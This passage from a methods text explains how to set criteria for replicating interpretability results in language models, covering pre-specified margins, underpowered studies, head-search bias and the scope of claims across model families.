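A team that chooses its criterion for a successful replication after seeing the data can report whichever outcome it prefers. The criterion should follow from the claim. Replicating "this head helps" requires only an effect in the right direction, while replicating "this head accounts for half a logit" requires an effect size within a specified range.

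The original 95% interval, 0.42 to 0.58, is too narrow to serve as that range because it doesn't include the sampling error in the second study. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.04 × √2, or 0.057, so 95% of the time a new estimate should fall within about 0.11 of the old one, between 0.39 and 0.61. If the true effect is the same in both studies, about 17% of new estimates will fall outside the original interval.

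At 10,000 prompts per study, the allowed difference shrinks to 0.011, so a trivial change in the effect would count as a failed replication. With samples this large, the researcher needs a margin based on what difference would matter in practice.

A small second study can also fail to settle the question. If ten new prompts give an average of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.40, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.54. The interval is compatible with both no effect and the original effect, so the team should report an inconclusive result, not a failed replication.

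One way to set a margin is to measure how much an exact repeat varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) did this to check whether changing how the GPUs shared the training work would affect the models. The limits, fixed in advance, allowed a new run to differ from the original run and its repeat by at most 1.25 times the distance between those two. Refusal rates generally had to stay within 3 percentage points. The new run differed from them by 1.16 and 1.249 times that distance. It barely passed, so readers would have had good reason to distrust the 1.25 limit if it had been chosen afterwards. A new random seed produced a distance more than five times that of the exact repeat, so the limit was strict compared with ordinary variation between seeds.

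The criterion also has to specify whether an unexpectedly good result counts as a failure. When Li and colleagues removed a direction from Llama's activations, they allowed a loss of up to 2% on most capability tests. Llama's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 81%, which passes a limit on losses but would fail a limit on changes in either direction. Li and colleagues had to correct an earlier reading that used the two-sided limit. Qwen3's score fell from 25% to 22%, which fails both limits.

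A team replicating a result in a second model usually has to search for a head with the same function, because head numbers do not carry over between models. Searching many heads makes it easier to find an apparent match by chance. If none of a model's 144 heads has a real effect and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.04, the largest estimate will be about 0.1 on average. The team can avoid this bias by choosing a head with half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. It should also decide in advance how large the effect must be and which other measurements would confirm the head's function.

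### When another family gives a different result

Failure to replicate a finding in a new model family counts against the claim that it holds for language models in general, but doesn't refute the claim about the first model. If a head copies names in GPT-2 small and no head does so in Pythia, the claim about GPT-2 small is as well supported as before.

Khatri's batch-size study is a good example of how to state a claim's scope. In Gemma-3-4B, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations about 11% further than converting from float32 to bfloat16 did. Only Gemma allowed this comparison on a single GPU, so Khatri presents the finding as evidence about one model at one size. A different result in Llama on a single GPU would be informative but would not contradict the paper.

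Researchers have to state in the original paper which models their claim covers. If their abstract refers to "language models", they cannot respond to a failed replication by saying they meant only GPT-2 small.

### Whether work on one model can be replicated

Some researchers may think that a finding from a single set of weights has not been replicated until it appears in another model. Ten teams could each test different prompts on GPT-2 small and get the same result, yet that result may reflect an accident of initialisation. Researchers also develop many of their methods on this model, so a method may work there partly because its developers kept the versions that worked on it. On this view, the weights are part of the data, so a study that reuses them does not use fully new data.

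The opposing view is that the weights are the object of study, so a replication does not need a second model. Two observatories can replicate a measurement of the Moon's mass even though there is only one Moon. Under the National Academies' definition, if the question is about GPT-2 small, testing it on new prompts is enough for a replication. Bai and colleagues likewise treat transfer to a new model as a test of generalisation, separate from reproducibility.

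The first view is better suited to claims about how transformers work, and the second to claims about a named model. A paper can avoid the dispute by stating what was new, as in "a second team replicated this effect in GPT-2 small on new templates, with its own code". If the effect disappears on those templates, the claim about the task fails for GPT-2 small, the only model it was meant to describe, and results from other model families cannot change that.
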